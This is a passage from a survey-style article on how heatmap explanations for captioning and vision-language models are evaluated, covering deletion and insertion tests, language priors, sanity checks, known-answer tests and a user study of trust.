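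Another precaution is to replace the evidence with something realistic. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) does this for text by generating altered inputs that still resemble the model's usual inputs. Results were consistent across different generators, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. The equivalent for a caption would be to repaint the umbrella as background instead of covering it with grey. An image editor can introduce new evidence, so the edited picture also needs checking.

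### When earlier words reveal the later ones

Tests of caption explanations usually rely on teacher forcing, which fixes the earlier words of the caption while the model predicts the next one. Petsiuk and colleagues did this when they applied RISE to a captioning model. The fixed words may make a later word likely even without the image.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 identified a painting as Leonardo da Vinci's. When the image was completely blurred, the model named Vincent van Gogh instead. But when the researchers kept the original answer and blurred the image, the later pieces of the name ("ardo", "da", "V" and "inci") remained about as likely as before. A deletion test for "inci" would suggest that the painting hardly mattered, although the model would not have written the name without it.

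An evaluation can hide or preserve this effect, depending on how it combines the tokens. Suppose blurring lowers the probability of "Leon" from 0.90 to 0.02 and the probability of each of the other four tokens from 0.99 to 0.97.

| Score for the whole name | Original image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.86 | 0.02 |

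The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly this name, so it includes the image's contribution to "Leon". The average makes that contribution look minor. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* uses average probabilities for its insertion and deletion scores, while *Tracing the Evidence* uses the geometric mean over the whole response.

A strong language prior also makes a good heatmap look worse. In the umbrella example, suppose the caption began "a woman in the rain holding an", which makes "umbrella" 60% likely without any image. If the curves keep their shape but run between 0.60 and 0.90, the deletion score worsens from 0.32 to 0.68. The insertion score rises from 0.66 to 0.81, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.34 to 0.13, even though the ranking of the regions is the same. Scores for different words are therefore hard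 to compare unless the evaluation also gives each word's probability without the image.

The problem tends to grow as the text gets longer. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, measured the Hellinger distance between a model's next-token probabilities with the image ($P$) and without it ($Q$):

$$\text{VD}(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Big\lVert \sqrt{P} - \sqrt{Q} \Big\rVert_2$$

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. It fell sharply as the model wrote more. Anand and colleagues explain that the text already contained information from the image. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also finds that access to the original image tokens matters less as generation proceeds. These results measure how much a model still depends on the image at a given step, not how much the image contributed to the answer overall.

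### Choosing which words to count

Tests that include words that barely depend on the image can hide differences between explanation methods. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* scored the same maps on whole answers and then only on "sensitive" tokens, whose scores changed by more than 0.2 when the researchers masked the entire image. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMVP questions.

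| Tokens counted | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | LLaVA-CAM | 0.776 | 0.775 | 0.001 |
| Whole answer | EAGLE | 0.796 | 0.747 | 0.049 |
| Sensitive tokens | LLaVA-CAM | 0.608 | 0.604 | 0.003 |
| Sensitive tokens | EAGLE | 0.687 | 0.503 | 0.184 |

EAGLE's gap is nearly four times as large on sensitive tokens, while LLaVA-CAM's is close to zero in both cases. For some answers, there is little to measure with any method because the image has a limited effect on the answer's probability. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, blurring the whole image reduced the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% for a quarter of MMVP questions.

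Counting only image-dependent tokens makes the test more sensitive, but it leaves out the words for which a good heatmap should be almost blank. Counting only nouns and other content words excludes words such as "a" and "on", which may depend on the number or arrangement of objects.

### Letting the model write a new caption

The alternative to teacher forcing is to mask the image and let the model write freely. The earlier words can then change too, so the test includes the image's indirect influence through them. But it is hard to decide whether the new caption still expresses the word being explained. If "a man rides a wave" becomes "a person surfing in the ocean", both "man" and "wave" have disappeared, but the model has described much the same scene.

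Sun and colleagues used both approaches to test LRP. They let the model write freely after masking image patches, and they used teacher forcing after deleting earlier words. The second test included only words after the sixth position, so that there was enough earlier text to delete. LRP's choices lowered the probability most often and by the largest average amount.

For object detectors, whose boxes can also move, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the label's probability in the deletion and insertion curves with their similarity score. For captions, researchers could compare the meanings of the old and new sentences, but the result would depend on the measure of similarity. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* found that the apparent effect of removing image tokens in question answering varied with how strictly answers were marked.

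Yes-or-no questions avoid paraphrase. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* used them to test whether removing image regions corrected a model's wrong answers. When the researchers removed at most 10% of the regions, EAGLE corrected more than twice as many answers as the best competing method on all three models. This test measures a change in what the model writes, although EAGLE had searched for regions that affected the probability of the correct answer.

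### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In the first test, they replaced trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images. Such networks have memorised the images and do no better than guessing on new ones.

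| Method | Result when the weights were randomised |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map stayed almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The map looked similar, but its positive and negative signs were scrambled |

The last row shows why a single measure of similarity is not enough. The maps remained similar to the originals when signs were ignored, but when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input image can dominate such maps. When a method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, a zero-valued pixel scores zero in any network, so the outline of a white digit on a black background survives. An ordinary edge detector, which doesn't depend on a model, produced pictures very similar to some of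 the heatmaps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the data. The researchers therefore built pictures with more than one object and trained networks to predict a label that depended on only one of them. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either. A method that fails the original test may still be sensitive to the model's weights on other tasks.

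*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that saliency methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomising the model's weights, but that the results depended on how the random weights were chosen.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both kinds of test to object detectors. Captioning and multimodal language models do not yet seem to have a standard version. A fully randomised captioner would write nonsense, so the caption would have to stay fixed. Researchers could then randomise the image network and the language model separately. If the saliency map for "umbrella" stayed the same after the language model was randomised, the map could not explain why the model chose that word.

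A simpler check is to keep the model the same, change the text and see whether the map changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with captions for different boxes in an image. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", Petsiuk and colleagues drew separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", a word that was not in the caption. Different maps are a good sign that the method responds to the text, though all of them could still be wrong.

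### Tests with known answers

The constructed pictures in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also provide a test with a known answer, because the researchers know which object determines the label. Two 2026 experiments with models that generate text had known answers too. Pan and colleagues hid variable assignments in a long text, and Osaka and colleagues swapped computer-generated scenes.

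*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests a model's own account of its evidence. The model receives two inputs, and annotators have marked which one supports the answer. It answers using both, then states what it would have answered from each alone. The researchers also run it on each input separately. Suppose it answers "red" from an image and a text together, "red" from the image alone and "blue" from the text alone. Its behavioural attribution is then the image. If it states that it would have answered "red" from the text alone and "blue" from the image alone, its stated attribution is the text. The study compares how often each kind of attribution matches the annotated evidence. The test identifies which input mattered, but not which region of an image.

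An edited pair of photographs would test a heatmap more precisely. Suppose two photographs are identical except that a woman holds an umbrella in one and a walking stick in the other, and the caption changes accordingly. The edited region must have caused the change, so a contrastive explanation of "umbrella" rather than "stick" should give that region a high score. It could also highlight the woman's hand, which is the same in both pictures but may help the model interpret what she is holding. The caption has to change for the test to work, because if the model writes "umbrella" both times, it may be relying on the rain, and a map that ignores the umbrella could be correct.

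Researchers know less about what a model uses in ordinary photographs. Chaszczewicz warns that success on a dataset with known answers may not carry over to real data.

### What people learn from heatmaps

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether explanations help people judge when a model will be right. They recruited 180 people with no background in computer vision or deep learning and randomly assigned them to nine groups. All the groups saw images of birds and a classifier's predictions. One group saw no explanations, and each of the other eight saw explanations from a different method. Five methods produce heatmaps (CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad). The other three explain predictions using concepts such as stripes (TCAV), features whose presence or absence supports the label (CEM), or changes that would lead to a different label (CVE).

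The main measures were justified positive trust, the share of the model's correct predictions that a person expected to be correct, and justified negative trust, the share of its errors that the person expected to be errors. Reliance is proportional to their sum. Both parts are needed because someone who always trusts the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Someone who anticipates 75% of the correct predictions and 25% of the errors has the same total, so they are no better at telling when the model will fail.

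Trust and reliance in the heatmap groups did not differ significantly from those in the group without explanations, but were significantly higher with TCAV and CVE. Akula and Zhu report ratings of the explanations on a scale from 0 to 9 but not the trust and reliance scores, so it is unclear how large the differences in trust and reliance were.

| Average rating | Five heatmap methods | TCAV, CEM and CVE |
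|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.5–2.1 | 6.1–7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 1.1–2.4 | 6.0–8.1 |
| Understandability | 3.1–4.5 | 5.3–5.5 |

The differences in understandability were not significant. In another test, people compared three networks that differed in reliability, and heatmaps again gave them no advantage over no explanation. Akula and Zhu also report that reliance grew more slowly over repeated sessions with heatmaps than without explanations, but that experiment had only eight participants.

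The paper's title is broader than its evidence. None of the five methods displays attention weights, and the classifier doesn't generate text. The study is evidence that heatmaps did not help newcomers predict one bird classifier's errors. A comparable study of captions could ask people to predict which objects a model will mention that aren't in the image, or to correct its captions with and without heatmaps. It would need to measure accuracy as well as satisfaction, since a convincing heatmap could make people accept more mistakes.

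Other researchers compare explanations with evidence that people have marked. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) used pairs of sentences in which annotators had highlighted the words that showed how the two were related. Attention weights matched these highlights only loosely, and less well than a simple rule based on the similarity of words in the two sentences. Nguyen and colleagues treat agreement with the highlights as a measure of plausibility. A faithful explanation might highlight words that an annotator would not, because the dataset contains accidental clues, such as words about animals that appear more often with one label.

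### How far the tests agree

The table gives three cases in which one method scores better than another on deletion but worse on a different test. The first comes from *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the second from *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* and the third from *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*. The better score in each pair is in bold.

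| Model or data | Methods | Deletion (lower is better) | Other test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | LRP / XRAI | **0.014** / 0.086 | Insertion: 0.28 / **0.40** |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MMVP questions | Grad-CAM / T-MM | **0.341** / 0.528 | Insertion: 0.501 / **0.589** |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, object words | TAM / IGOS++ | **0.317** / 0.348 | Pointing game: 53.7% / **67.3%** |

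In the second case, the pattern held on all four datasets tested with that model. Grad-CAM beat T-MM, a method for transformers, on deletion and lost to it on insertion. The third case compares a test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility, so some disagreement is expected.

Different tests can also rank methods in the same order. In four models, Liang and colleagues found that ERCR, TAM and the raw map ranked in the same order on object overlap, deletion and insertion. All three start from the same kind of map, so agreement is easier than when the tests compare a gradient with a mask.

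Agreement between two explanation methods is weak evidence that either is right. Chaszczewicz cites work that found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, and points out that using one method to judge another assumes the first is nearly ideal.

### What an evaluation should report

A sound evaluation of a caption explanation would report:

- the exact target score, the words counted, how their scores were combined, and each word's probability without the image;
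- deletion and insertion curves with the caption held fixed, for at least two fillers and several amounts of masking, alongside random and centre-based rankings;
- the captions that the model writes freely after masking, with paraphrases counted separately from lost objects;
- how the map changes when the word changes and when the image network or the language model is randomised, with positive and negative scores kept apart;
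- results on edited images for which the caption is known to depend on the edited region;
- agreement with human boxes, labelled as plausibility;
- for an explanation meant to help users, how accurately people predict or correct the model's captions with it and without it.

Researchers should report results separately for nouns, words describing relations and function words, because a method that locates "umbrella" well may fail on "holding". They should also state whether the explanation method directly optimises any of the scores used to evaluate it, as EAGLE and IGOS++ do.
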